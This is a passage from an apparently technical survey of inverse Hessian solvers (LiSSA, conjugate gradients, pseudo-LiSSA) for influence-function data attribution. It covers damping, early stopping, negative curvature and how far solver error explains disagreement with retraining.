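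*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists λ = 0.001, 1,000 steps and a scale of 5 (η = 0.2) as its defaults for LiSSA. With these settings, early stopping adds damping of 1/(0.2 × 1,000) = 0.005, five times the nominal value, so reducing λ to zero would lower the total only from 0.006 to 0.005. Klochkov and Liu recommend T = 2/(ηλ) steps, which adds damping of λ/2 and leaves the flattest entries at 86% of their damped values.

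*Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) gives the same expression, gᵀ(I − ηA)^T A⁻¹v, for the missing part of the score in a method that simulates T steps of gradient descent on the model itself. Very long runs of that method with the largest step size were slightly less accurate, perhaps because the simulated parameters left the region where the curvature estimate holds. LiSSA doesn't have this problem because it keeps the model's parameters fixed.

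Conjugate gradients (CG) also converges last in the flat directions, but stopping it early is not equivalent to adding any single amount of damping. After two steps in the three-curvature example, CG gives u = (0.09, 2.04, 2.25). The entry for the flat direction is too small, as it would be with more damping. But the middle entry is about twice its correct value of 0.99, and positive damping can only shrink entries. CG's polynomial also depends on g, so different queries get different filters even after the same number of steps. The truncated Neumann series applies the same filter to every query, which makes its errors easier to predict.

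### Starting from the query gradient

Starting from the query gradient instead of zero hardly affects a long run, but it matters in a short one. With u₀ = g, the weight on each direction gains an extra term:

[1 − (1 − η(μ + λ))^T] / (μ + λ) + (1 − η(μ + λ))^T

Wang and colleagues note that before the first step, every weight is 1 and the scores are plain dot products. The extra term from starting at 1 then shrinks, quickly in high-curvature directions and slowly in low-curvature ones. If the weights started at zero, those in low-curvature directions would grow by about η per step, so starting at 1 is equivalent to taking about 1/η steps from zero. That is about 11 steps at η = 0.09 and 10,000 at η = 0.0001.

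In a run of 1,000 steps at η = 0.0001, the starting point therefore matters more than the iteration. The flat entry in the example is 0.10 when the run starts from zero and 1.10 when it starts from g, while the correct value is 50. Both runs are still close to a dot product in the flat directions. The run from g happens to separate steep directions from flat ones slightly better. Its steep-to-flat weight ratio is 0.39, compared with 0.63 for the run from zero, but the converged ratio is 0.002.

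Some programs use the unscaled recursion, which adds g rather than ηg at each step. In these programs, s₀ = g corresponds to u₀ = ηg, the value that a run started from zero reaches after one step. Initializing at g therefore saves only one step with the unscaled recursion, whereas it can save thousands with the scaled one.

### Attribution signal in flat directions

Truncation would be harmless if flat directions contributed only noise to the scores. Wang and colleagues tested this on four-layer networks trained on 6,144 images each from MNIST and FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images. They set λ to 10⁻⁴, about a fiftieth of the value in their main experiments, so that damping wouldn't hide the effect of flat directions.

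Computing the true eigenvectors of the Gauss-Newton Hessian was infeasible, so they used those of EK-FAC, a layer-by-layer approximation. They defined five nested subspaces, spanned by the eigenvectors with eigenvalues above 10⁻¹, 10⁻², 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵. As the solver ran, they projected u onto each subspace, computed influence scores from the projection alone, and measured their LDS.

With the plain Neumann series, the quadratic q levelled off first in the steepest subspace and later in those that included flatter directions. The LDS kept rising after the steep directions had converged, and the gap widened between scores that used the flatter directions and those that didn't. Projecting onto the steep directions alone lowered the LDS substantially. The preconditioned solver, ASTRA, converged in the same order but with much less delay.

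The plain series was unlikely to converge. With step sizes of 0.1 for MNIST and 0.01 for FashionMNIST, reducing the extra damping to λ = 10⁻⁴ would take 100,000 steps on MNIST and a million on FashionMNIST.

The experiment is good evidence that discarding flat directions loses information, at least for these two small networks. It is weaker evidence about any particular band of curvature, because each subspace contains all the steeper ones plus many more directions, and the EK-FAC eigenvectors only approximate the true ones. Since λ was the same throughout, the results also don't establish that 10⁻⁴ is a better damping value than the larger one in the main experiments.

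### What the inverse adds to gradient similarity

Many attribution methods for language models skip the inverse Hessian and compare gradients directly. Klochkov and Liu wanted to find out what these methods miss. To avoid cherry-picking examples, they had Claude 3 Opus write ten factual sentences, on subjects such as the Great Wall of China and the first Moon landing, and a paraphrase of each. They then computed the gradient of OPT 1.3B's loss on each of the 20 sentences and compared every pair in two ways.

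The first measure was the cosine similarity of the gradients. The second replaced each dot product with an influence score at λ = 5 and normalised it by each sentence's influence on itself. Unrelated sentences generally scored as less similar on the second measure, so the paraphrases stood out more clearly.

Their explanation is that steep directions reflect features common to most text, such as grammar and sentence structure, while flatter ones carry more specific content. OPT's largest eigenvalue is about 780, so at λ = 5 the steepest direction keeps less than 1% of its weight. They compare this downweighting to TF-IDF, a text search method that gives common words less weight than rare ones, and show that the influence function for a simple bag-of-words model is a form of TF-IDF. *Steering by Influence* uses the inverse for a similar reason, to favour influence specific to a concept over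 changes that would broadly disturb the model's predictions.

The test is small, and it measures similarity between sentences instead of the effect of training on them. A sentence and its paraphrase are easy to match because they share names and dates. The damping may also have been higher than stated. If the printed step size of 0.003 was a misprint for 0.0003, the run's 1,000 steps added about 3.3 to the nominal damping of 5.

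Still, the result indicates that a heavily damped inverse can differ usefully from a dot product. LiSSA can suppress the few steepest directions in hundreds of steps, because λ only has to be well below their curvature. Telling the flatter directions apart takes much more computation, because it requires a smaller λ and proportionally more steps. At λ = 5, a direction with curvature 0.5 gets a relative weight of 0.91 and one with curvature 0.005 gets 0.999, although the undamped inverse would give the second a hundred times the weight of the first. These differences may matter for attribution, since the LDS rose as the flat entries grew on MNIST and FashionMNIST.

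### Choosing λ

Wang, Deng and colleagues measured the LDS over a range of λ values and found that it often rises to a single peak as λ increases, then declines. They also proved that a closely related correlation increases with λ when λ is small, under assumptions that they admit do not always strictly hold. The proof uses the exact inverse of the damped empirical Fisher matrix, so damping has a benefit beyond helping the solver.

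In their most striking result, raising λ from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² tripled the LDS of influence scores computed with CG. This result is harder to interpret because CG ran for a fixed number of steps, ten by default, and a larger λ brings a ten-step run closer to convergence. A larger λ also counteracts any negative eigenvalues in the Hessian. The improvement could come from better scores at convergence, a more accurate solve, or both.

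In their experiments with TRAK, which projects gradients to a lower dimension before inverting, keeping 8,192 dimensions gave poor results with little damping. Once they tuned λ, the higher dimension gave a better LDS than a lower one. The additional directions carried signal, but with little damping the inverse gave some of them too much weight.

Choosing λ by LDS requires retraining many models, so Wang, Deng and colleagues propose a substitute that needs only the trained one. With F for the empirical Fisher matrix, they compute

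tₖ = gᵀ(F + λI)⁻ᵏFg, for k = 1, 2, 3

ξ = t₂ / √(t₁t₃)

and pick the λ for which ξ, averaged over a set of test examples, is closest to 0.5. In the eigenvector basis, ξ is the mean of the filter weights 1/(μ + λ) divided by their root mean square, where each direction counts in proportion to its contribution to t₁. When λ is very large, the weights are nearly equal and ξ approaches 1. When a few flat directions have far larger weights than the rest, ξ is small. A value of 0.5 lies between a plain dot product and a score that a few flat directions dominate.

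They tested the rule in six settings, from logistic regression on MNIST to a transformer that generates music. The chosen λ was generally much better than zero and often close to the best value, and thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well. Setting λ to a fixed quantile of the eigenvalues did not work consistently. In all six settings, the model was small enough, or the projection strong enough, to make the inverse easy to compute. With LiSSA, t₃ needs a second solve that starts from the result of the first, so each test example takes two solves per candidate λ.

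Wang and colleagues instead take λ from the training run. Gradient descent with learning rate α for K steps is also a truncated series, and it remains far from converged in directions with curvature well below 1/(αK). A model retrained for as long would not converge in those directions either, so λ = 1/(αK) reasonably approximates the effect of retraining. The rule comes from SOURCE, an attribution method that divides training into segments and approximates the effect of an example across them. Their MNIST network was trained with a learning rate of 0.03 and momentum of 0.9, for an effective rate of about 0.3, in three segments of 640 steps each. The rule gives λ = 1/(0.3 × 640) = 0.0052. For a FashionMNIST network trained for three epochs at a lower rate, it gives 0.10.

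A single λ may not suit every layer. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) found that curvature in its fine-tuned language models varied by orders of magnitude with depth, so a fixed λ would overwhelm the curvature in some layers and be negligible in others. For two projection methods, the paper set the damping of each layer's block to a thousandth of the block's average curvature. For EK-FAC it used a λ of 10⁻¹², which is effectively no damping. EK-FAC inverts its approximation directly, so a tiny λ doesn't slow it down, but LiSSA would need too many steps to be practical. LiSSA can use a separate λ for each layer, but the largest eigenvalue and the smallest λ still determine the number of steps.

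A hard cutoff removes the flattest directions instead of damping them. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) used no damping and discarded every eigenvalue of magnitude 10⁻⁴ or less, to avoid biasing their comparison of curvature approximations. A direction just above the cutoff gets a weight of almost 10,000 and one just below gets zero, whereas damping of 10⁻⁴ would give both about 5,000. They did not vary the cutoff or compare it with damping, and they list both as future work.

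Sweeping over λ is easier with CG than with LiSSA. The vectors g, Ag, A²g and so on span the same subspace for every λ, so the same HVPs can be reused for many values if the program stores a few extra vectors for each. LiSSA needs a new run for each λ, and the runs must be long enough to keep 1/(ηT) well below the smallest λ in the sweep. Otherwise, lowering λ barely changes the total damping, and the scores look insensitive to λ.

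## Negative curvature in non-convex losses

Both solvers converge slowly along flat directions, but they do converge. If the loss curves downwards so strongly in some direction that the curvature plus the damping is below zero, LiSSA moves further from the solution at every step, and conjugate gradients can step the wrong way.

### Why trained networks have it

For the usual losses, the Gauss-Newton Hessian G has no negative eigenvalues, so all the negative curvature of H comes from the remainder that G leaves out. Every term of the remainder contains the derivative of the loss with respect to one of the network's outputs. With cross-entropy, these derivatives are the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot labels, so the remainder vanishes if the network fits every example perfectly, but training normally stops before then. In an experiment in *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in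 overparameterized neural networks* (2019), a network settled at different training losses depending on the batch size and learning rate, and the sum of the Hessian's negative eigenvalues was linear in the loss.

The remainder matters most in directions where G has zero curvature. The image classifier VGG11 has 28 million parameters, but with 50,000 training images and ten classes, G has rank at most 500,000, so at least 27.5 million of its eigenvalues are zero. In the corresponding directions, the curvature comes entirely from the remainder and can be positive or negative. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) attributes the few very large eigenvalues of such networks to G and most of the remaining spectrum to the remainder. More careful training doesn't remove the negative eigenvalues. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) reports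 them in VGG11 after hundreds of passes over the data, with an initial learning rate chosen from 100 candidates.

The Hessians of language models have negative eigenvalues too, though their size varies. *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (2024) tracks the ratio of the largest negative eigenvalue to the largest positive one as three models were fine-tuned. The ratio shrank for GPT-2 Large and BART but stayed higher for RoBERTa. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) found negative eigenvalues in a language model with 150 million parameters. When they rescaled the parameters as the Adam optimiser does, the largest negative eigenvalues were as large in magnitude as the positive ones for a training batch size of 64, and much larger for 1,024.

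Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, found extremely large negative eigenvalues for OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model, the largest model measured so far. They call the result only indicative. They took ten steps of the Lanczos method, which estimates eigenvalues from repeated HVPs, and used Wikipedia text because OpenAI has not disclosed the training data. There is no reason to expect a model to be at a minimum of the loss on data it wasn't trained on, so H should have more negative curvature when computed from a substitute corpus than from the training data.

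### A saddle point instead of a minimum

The derivation of the influence formula assumed that θ̂ minimises the training loss. The algebra also works at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss curves up in some directions and down in others. The formula then predicts how the saddle point would move if an example gained weight. Training would not end at the new saddle point, because gradient descent moves away from a saddle along the directions of negative curvature.

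In practice the gradient isn't zero either. Koh and Liang considered a single Newton step from θ̂ after adding weight ε to an example z. To first order, it changes the parameters by

−H⁻¹∇C(θ̂) − εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

The first term is the same for every training example, so the differences between examples still come from the second term, the usual influence. This is a reasonable defence of the formula when training stopped a little early. But a Newton step goes to the stationary point of the local quadratic approximation, and that point is a minimum only if H is positive definite.

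Negative curvature can also produce scores with the wrong sign. If a training example's gradient has length 1 and lies along a direction of curvature −0.05, and λ = 0.01, then the weight on this direction is 1/(−0.05 + 0.01) = −25. The example's score for its own loss is therefore negative, which can't happen with a positive definite matrix. According to the formula, deleting the example would make the model better at predicting it.

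### A LiSSA run that looks stable

Suppose the running example has this as a fourth direction, with an entry of 1 in g. The exact solution is now u = (0.10, 0.99, 50, −25). With η = 0.09, each step multiplies the error in the new direction by

1 − 0.09 × (−0.05 + 0.01) = 1.0036

Starting from zero and using the exact matrix, the recursion gives:

| After step | Flat entry (exact: 50) | Negative-curvature entry (exact: −25) | Length of residual |
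|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 1.48 |
| 100 | 8.2 | 10.8 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 41.7 | 884 | 36.4 |
| 2,560 | 49.5 | 247,000 | 9,890 |

After 100 steps, nothing looks wrong, because the error in the new direction has grown by only 43% and the residual is shorter than it was at the start. The residual stays below its starting length until about step 170. Doubling the number of steps reveals little, since the two entries at step 200 are 15.1 and 26.3, which looks like ordinary slow convergence. By step 2,560, when the flat entry is within 1% of its correct value, the error in the new direction has grown nearly 10,000-fold and determines almost every score. The numbers still fit in single precision and would not overflow until about step 23,800.

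A smaller step size η doesn't help. After T steps the error has grown by a factor of roughly exp(0.04ηT), and the flat entry converges only when ηT reaches about 230. By then the error has grown about 10,000-fold for any small η.

Short runs look stable because stopping early acts as extra damping. At step 100 this adds 1/(ηT) = 0.11, more than enough to offset a damped curvature of −0.04. A user who stops there gets finite and possibly useful scores, but for a much more heavily damped matrix than the one the user specified.

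### Conjugate gradients uphill

CG divides by dᵀAd, the curvature along the search direction d, to find its step length. On the same four-direction system it takes these steps:

| Step | dᵀAd | Step length | Flat entry | Negative-curvature entry | q(u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | −0.73 |
| 2 | 9.60 | 0.98 | 3.63 | 3.65 | −5.32 |
| 3 | −0.32 | −23.3 | −80.8 | −86.3 | 82.9 |
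| 4 | 0.86 | 14.9 | 50 | −25 | −13.0 |

At the third step, dᵀAd is negative, so q has a maximum along d instead of a minimum. The step-length formula gives a backward step to that maximum, and q rises from −5.3 to 82.9. The fourth step still reaches the exact solution because the matrix has only four distinct eigenvalues. A run on a real network stops long before it would reach the exact solution, and it may stop right after a step like the third.

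CG can also break down. For example, if the damped curvatures are 1 and −1 and g = (1, 1), then dᵀAd is zero at the first step and the step length is undefined. The system still has a solution, u = (1, −1), which is a saddle point of q.

Unlike LiSSA, CG computes dᵀAd at every step, where d is the search direction and A is the damped matrix. A negative value proves that A has a negative eigenvalue, so CG can detect the problem without extra computation. But A may have a negative eigenvalue even if dᵀAd is positive at every step.

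This failure is easy to mistake for a failure of influence functions themselves. According to an appendix to *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023), influence scores computed with CG always gave correlations that oscillated around zero, so they had no predictive power. Switching to the conjugate residual method fixed the problem. It chooses steps that reduce the norm of the residual g − Au instead of lowering q, so it has no maximum to step towards. MINRES, a standard solver for symmetric indefinite systems, minimises the same norm and avoids the breakdowns that the conjugate residual method can still have.

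Both methods need exact products, as CG does, and they converge more slowly on an indefinite matrix because their error polynomial must equal 1 at zero and be small on both sides of it. If the eigenvalues extend equally far on both sides, the guaranteed rate depends on κ instead of √κ, where κ is now the ratio of the largest to the smallest absolute eigenvalue. These methods solve only the numerical problem, so the vector they converge to still describes a saddle point and contains the entry of −25.

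### More damping or larger batches

The simplest remedy is to raise λ until it outweighs the most negative eigenvalue. It has to do so by a clear margin, as the weights in the four-direction example show:

| λ | Steep weight | Flat weight | Negative-curvature weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.100 | 50 | −25 |
| 0.04 | 0.100 | 20 | −100 |
| 0.06 | 0.099 | 14.3 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.099 | 9.1 | 20 |
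| 1 | 0.091 | 0.99 | 1.05 |

Raising λ from 0.01 to 0.04 makes the problem worse because it brings the damped curvature closer to zero. At λ = 0.06 the matrix is positive definite and both solvers work, but the direction of negative curvature now has seven times the weight of the flat direction. It keeps the largest weight at any higher λ, although the weights become more nearly equal as λ grows.

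The damping needed depends on the network. Klochkov and Liu point out that the negative eigenvalues are not necessarily small, so a damped Hessian can still be degenerate. If the most negative eigenvalue is a tenth the magnitude of the largest positive one, setting λ to twice the magnitude of the negative eigenvalue reduces the condition number to 12. The system is then easy to solve, but the scores are close to plain gradient dot products.

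Larger batches help less with negative curvature than with sampling noise. In expectation, LiSSA follows the recursion for the full Hessian whatever the batch size, so the factor of 1.0036 remains. When CG runs on a fixed subsample, the smallest eigenvalue of the subsample's Hessian is on average no higher than that of the full Hessian, so a small sample can add negative curvature. A larger sample can reduce this added curvature, but it can't remove negative curvature that is already in the full Hessian.

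### The Gauss-Newton Hessian

Replacing H with G removes the negative curvature, since G + λI is positive definite for every positive λ. The rest of the recursion stays the same, and Grosse and colleagues write LiSSA with G. Klochkov and Liu compute each product of G with a vector using three forward passes and one backward pass.

G differs from the Hessian most in the flat directions, to which the inverse gives the most weight. Suppose that G contributes 0.002 to the Hessian's curvature in the fourth direction and the remainder contributes −0.052. With λ = 0.01, replacing the Hessian with G changes the weight from −25 to 1/0.012, or about 83. The scores then estimate the PBRF, for which G is the correct matrix, and anyone who wants the effect of ordinary retraining has to assume that it is close to the PBRF.

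There is some reason to think the remainder can often be dropped. With cross-entropy, its expected value is zero if the labels are drawn from the model's own predictions, so G is the expected Hessian if the predicted probabilities are exactly right. Meterez and colleagues found some empirical support by replacing their language model's training loss with a quadratic built from G around a saved checkpoint, then continuing training on the quadratic. They used G because a quadratic with negative curvature has no lower bound. From checkpoints at 80% of training or later, the quadratic predicted the fall in the real loss to within 10% for at least another 5% of the training budget. From checkpoints in the first half, it stayed that accurate for at most 2% of the budget. They didn't run the same test with H, though, and predicting the total loss well doesn't guarantee accurate scores for single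 examples.

Lev and Wilson's direct comparison also supports using G, since their Gauss-Newton version of LiSSA kept working at settings where the Hessian version failed. G is the only available remedy that makes both solvers reliable without requiring a large λ.

### Squaring the matrix

Another way to get rid of negative eigenvalues is to square them. Multiplying both sides of Hu = g by H gives H²u = Hg, which has the same solution if H is invertible, and H² is then positive definite. Lyu, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Influence Functions for Better Model Change Estimates*, apply the LiSSA recursion to this system and call the method pseudo-LiSSA:

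uₜ = uₜ₋₁ − ηH(Huₜ₋₁ − g)

Each step takes two HVPs, which need independent batches for the same reason successive LiSSA steps do. Lyu and colleagues prove that the expected value of u then converges to the exact solution without damping. Their program halves η and restarts whenever the run diverges.

But squaring the matrix also squares its condition number. Without damping, κ in the four-direction example rises from 1,000 to a million. At η = 0.01, the reciprocal of the largest eigenvalue of H², the flat direction needs 4.6 million steps to come within 1% of its solution, whereas the ordinary recursion for the three original directions needs about 4,600. After 2,560 steps, pseudo-LiSSA gives u = (0.10, 1.00, 0.26, −1.24), while the exact answer is (0.10, 1, 100, −20). The run is stable, but the flat entry is far too small. In a short run, the ordinary recursion gives every flat direction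 the same weight, about ηT. Pseudo-LiSSA gives it ηTμ, which is close to zero when the curvature μ is small, so early stopping suppresses flat directions rather than just failing to amplify them.

Lyu and colleagues reduce the problem by solving for only a tenth of the parameters, which they choose for relevance to the data and to avoid low curvature. This suits their goal of editing a model to forget a class of examples, but using it for attribution would ignore the influence that passes through the other 90% of parameters.

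They report that pseudo-LiSSA reached a residual of 0.039 on models with up to 20 million parameters, 9.6 times smaller than the 0.379 for CG, the best existing solver. However, they measured the two residuals differently. For the other solvers they used the length of Hu − g, but for the 10% version they multiplied the residual by the transposed Hessian block before measuring it, which shrinks errors in flat directions. In the four-direction example, the result after 2,560 steps has a relative residual of 0.68 by the ordinary measure and 0.024 by the other, so the same vector looks almost 30 times as accurate.

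Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid solving a linear system. They move the parameters randomly around θ̂, with a penalty on distance from it, and record the losses on the query and the training examples. A training example's influence score is the negative covariance between its loss and the query's. They acknowledge that sampling accurately around a network's parameters is notoriously difficult and that the usual convergence guarantees may not hold.

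### Koh and Liang's small network

Early evidence that influence functions could tolerate non-convexity came from Koh and Liang, who trained a network of 2,616 parameters on a tenth of MNIST for 500,000 steps. The network had not converged, though another 500,000 steps, each a full pass over the data, lowered the training loss only from 0.14 to 0.12. Its Hessian was not positive definite without damping. Using CG with a damping of λ = 0.01, they found a correlation of 0.86 between the influence estimates and the results of retraining.

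This was an easy case because the network is small. Its Hessian has about 6.8 million entries, few enough for an ordinary computer to store and invert directly. With roughly 5,500 training images and ten outputs, the rank bound on G is 55,000, far above the number of parameters. G therefore need not have the millions of flat directions that it has in VGG11, where the remainder determines the sign of the curvature. A λ of 0.01 was apparently enough to outweigh the negative eigenvalues here, but we cannot infer from this what value a larger network needs.

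Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated the test on a similar network, trained with and without a penalty on large weights. With the penalty, the scores of the 100 most influential training images agreed with retraining, although the rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. Agreement was much weaker for training images around the 30th percentile of influence. Without the penalty, it was poor for both groups. The penalty adds a positive constant to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, as damping does, but it also changes the trained model. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether agreement improved because the Hessian was better conditioned or because the model was easier to explain.

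## How much of the error comes from the solver

When influence scores disagree with retraining, the iHVP may be inaccurate, the influence formula may describe the network poorly, or the retraining result may be too noisy to predict. A better step size or a longer solver run can fix only an inaccurate iHVP. On a very small network, inverting the Hessian directly gives the scores a perfect solver would return, so the solver's error can be measured separately from the rest.

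### Exact and stochastic solves on Iris

Basu and colleagues made this comparison in the 2020 study that gave influence functions a reputation for fragility. They trained small networks on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers with four measurements each, for 60,000 full-batch steps. They chose the test flower with the highest loss and deleted training examples, one at a time, from the sixth of the training set with the most influence on it. After each deletion they retrained for 7,500 steps from the trained parameters and compared the change in loss with the influence score.

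For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the exact scores had a rank correlation of 0.97 with retraining when training included weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Without weight decay, the correlation was 0.51, and damping of 0.001 was added because the Hessian was singular. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and a network with eight layers also did considerably worse than a shallow one. Solver error can't explain any of these drops, because no iterative solver was used.

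When Basu and colleagues used LiSSA instead of the exact inverse on Iris, the correlations were only marginally lower, though the difference grew with depth. Some growth is expected because the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian also rose with depth, and LiSSA then needs more steps. In their introduction, they call stochastic estimates "erroneous, especially when the network is deep", a stronger claim than the Iris comparison supports.

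Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size. Weight decay still improved the correlation, but they found no significant effect of width or depth. They attribute the effect reported earlier to a lack of repetition and statistical testing.

However, their version of the experiment was easier for deep networks, because they computed scores from only the last layer's parameters and retrained only that layer. With the earlier layers frozen, the last layer of an ordinary classifier is a logistic regression on fixed features, so the problem is convex however deep the network is. Their result is good evidence that one run per network is too few, but it doesn't show that depth is harmless when the scores cover every layer.

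Epifano and colleagues also object to using rank correlation. In their example, a network trained on Iris and a larger one trained on MNIST each had a rank correlation of about 0.85, but the predicted and actual changes matched up to scale only on Iris. A high rank correlation is therefore not good evidence that the predicted effect sizes are accurate. This objection can't explain a low rank correlation, because predictions of the right size would also be in the right order.

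### Larger networks and noisier targets

Basu and colleagues next tested networks that were too large for an exact inverse. For each network they chose the test image with the highest loss and another with the median loss, and retrained without each of the 40 most influential training images. The rank correlations were:

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no weight decay |
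|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The small convolutional network (CNN) has 2,600 parameters and LeNet has 44,000. The other networks are much larger and score poorly on MNIST. The pattern is less clear on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Removing weight decay raised the correlation for three of the five networks on CIFAR-10, although it had lowered it on Iris.

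Each figure comes from 40 deletions and one test image, so the differences between neighbouring rows mean little. A correlation of 0.26 over 40 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.06 to 0.53. Epifano and colleagues ran a similar test ten times per network and found a significant correlation only for a small fully connected network on MNIST, not for the larger networks.

LiSSA may have caused some of the disagreement in the table, but nobody can tell how much without an exact solution for comparison. Basu and colleagues used the ordinary Hessian, which can have negative curvature, and they describe a version of LiSSA that draws one training example per step. Klochkov and Liu recommend at least 100 images per step for a ResNet-18 trained on a different dataset.

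On ImageNet, the retraining target itself was unreliable. Basu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet's 1.2 million images, picked two test images, and deleted the 50 most influential training images one at a time. After two more epochs (passes over the data), the correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was below 0.15 for both test images.

They then trained for the same two epochs without deleting anything. The loss on one test image fell by 0.679 from 2.634, and the loss on the other rose by 0.066 from 0.081. These changes are large, and deleting one image in 1.2 million should have a far smaller effect. If the effect of extra training varies even slightly from run to run, that variation can hide the effect of the deletion, and a perfect solver could also have scored below 0.15. Basu and colleagues suggest deleting groups of examples to get a stronger signal.

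Epifano and colleagues found a similar problem at a smaller scale when they tracked the test loss during retraining. The loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped sharply on MNIST, which suggests that the MNIST network had left the minimum where the scores were computed. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) list sensitivity to retraining randomness among the reasons to doubt leave-one-out as a target at all in *Under the Influence*.

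### Splitting the gap into five parts

Bae and colleagues measured the solver's share of the disagreement. They started with retraining from scratch and changed one thing at a time until they arrived at the score that LiSSA computes:

- Starting from the trained parameters instead of the original random ones gives the warm-start gap.
- Adding the damping penalty gives the proximity gap.
- Replacing the training loss with the Bregman divergence gives the non-convergence gap. The result of this step is the PBRF.
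- Replacing the network and the loss with local approximations gives the linearisation error. The solution is now exactly the damped Gauss-Newton influence.
- Replacing that solution with LiSSA's estimate gives the solver error.

They deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and measured each part as the average distance between the networks' outputs on the training set. LiSSA ran for 5,000 or 10,000 steps with five repeats, and they tuned its scale until it converged. Some of the results were:

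| Model and dataset | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two-hidden-layer network, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 7.434 | 5.393 | 3.748 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
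| Small transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The solver error was largest for the transformer, a two-layer language model, where it made up about 2% of the sum of the five parts. Almost all the disagreement came from the first three parts, which even a perfect solver would leave unchanged. Bae and colleagues call these three gaps instead of errors because they are differences between questions.

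The figures are weaker evidence that LiSSA solved the system accurately. Deleting one example barely changes a network's outputs, so the change LiSSA has to predict is itself small. If LiSSA had returned a vector of zeros, its "solver error" would have been only as large as that change. LeNet's solver error was 0.001 and its linearisation error rounded to zero, yet its rank correlation with the PBRF was only 0.52. The correlations with the PBRF are therefore the better test of accuracy.

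The choice of matrix affected the results of this test. On Concrete, a small regression dataset, replacing the Gauss-Newton Hessian with the ordinary Hessian raised the solver error from 0.001 to 0.017, and the rank correlation with the PBRF fell from 0.94 to 0.71. On FashionMNIST, the correlation fell only from 0.92 to 0.88.

Bae and colleagues also tried to remove the effect of extra training from the retraining target. They retrained twice from the trained parameters, once with all the data and once without the deleted example, and took the difference. The correlation between the influence estimates and the change in test loss rose from 0.21 to 0.73 on MNIST and from 0.05 to 0.69 on FashionMNIST. The influence estimates were the same in both comparisons, so the low correlations came mostly from the target. The same correction might have helped on ImageNet, but the two runs would have to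 share their random choices closely enough for the difference to show the effect of one image in 1.2 million.

A more accurate solver can't remove all the error in predicting what a long training run would have produced without an example. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) shows that the formula's predictions get worse as training continues after an example's weight changes, because the parameters of the changed and unchanged runs move apart. This happens even when training is deterministic, and the paper illustrates it with the language model BERT and a ResNet. The formula is more useful over a shorter horizon. Schioppa and colleagues could correct the model's wrong predictions by taking a few fine-tuning steps on influential examples.

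### Checking LiSSA against the PBRF on ImageNet

Klochkov and Liu used the PBRF to test LiSSA on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. They chose 25 training images and 500 test images from ImageNet at random and solved for the iHVP of each training image, using the settings from their rules. The dot products of each iHVP with the 500 test gradients gave 500 scores per training image. For comparison, they fine-tuned the network on the PBRF objective, with a weight of ε = 10⁻⁸ on the same training image, and recorded how the 500 test losses changed.

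Klochkov and Liu describe three outcomes when comparing LiSSA scores with the PBRF. For some training images, the two agreed closely. For others, both were so near zero that the comparison was uninformative. For the rest, both were large but disagreed, which Klochkov and Liu attribute to fine-tuning that moved the network too far for a quadratic approximation to hold.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with their settings. The exact solution u has length at most ‖g‖/λ, where g is now the gradient of the training image. The PBRF moves the parameters by about εu, so with λ = 5, even a gradient of length 1,000 would move them a total distance of only about 2 × 10⁻⁶. A quadratic approximation should be very accurate at that distance unless the fine-tuning run was diverging.

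Sampling noise is a plausible alternative explanation. Klochkov and Liu used the same batch size for the fine-tuning runs as for LiSSA. If they used the suspiciously small batch of 5 images they list for ResNet-50, noise could have made both results large, and different random batches could have made them disagree. Noise wouldn't explain disagreements on ResNet-18, whose batch of 100 followed the rule.

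The agreement in the successful cases also needs care, because they matched the learning rate and the number of steps as well. Suppose fine-tuning has moved the parameters by δ. For small movements, the gradient of the PBRF objective is (G + λI)δ + εg, so one step of gradient descent gives

δₜ = δₜ₋₁ − η[(G + λI)δₜ₋₁ + εg]

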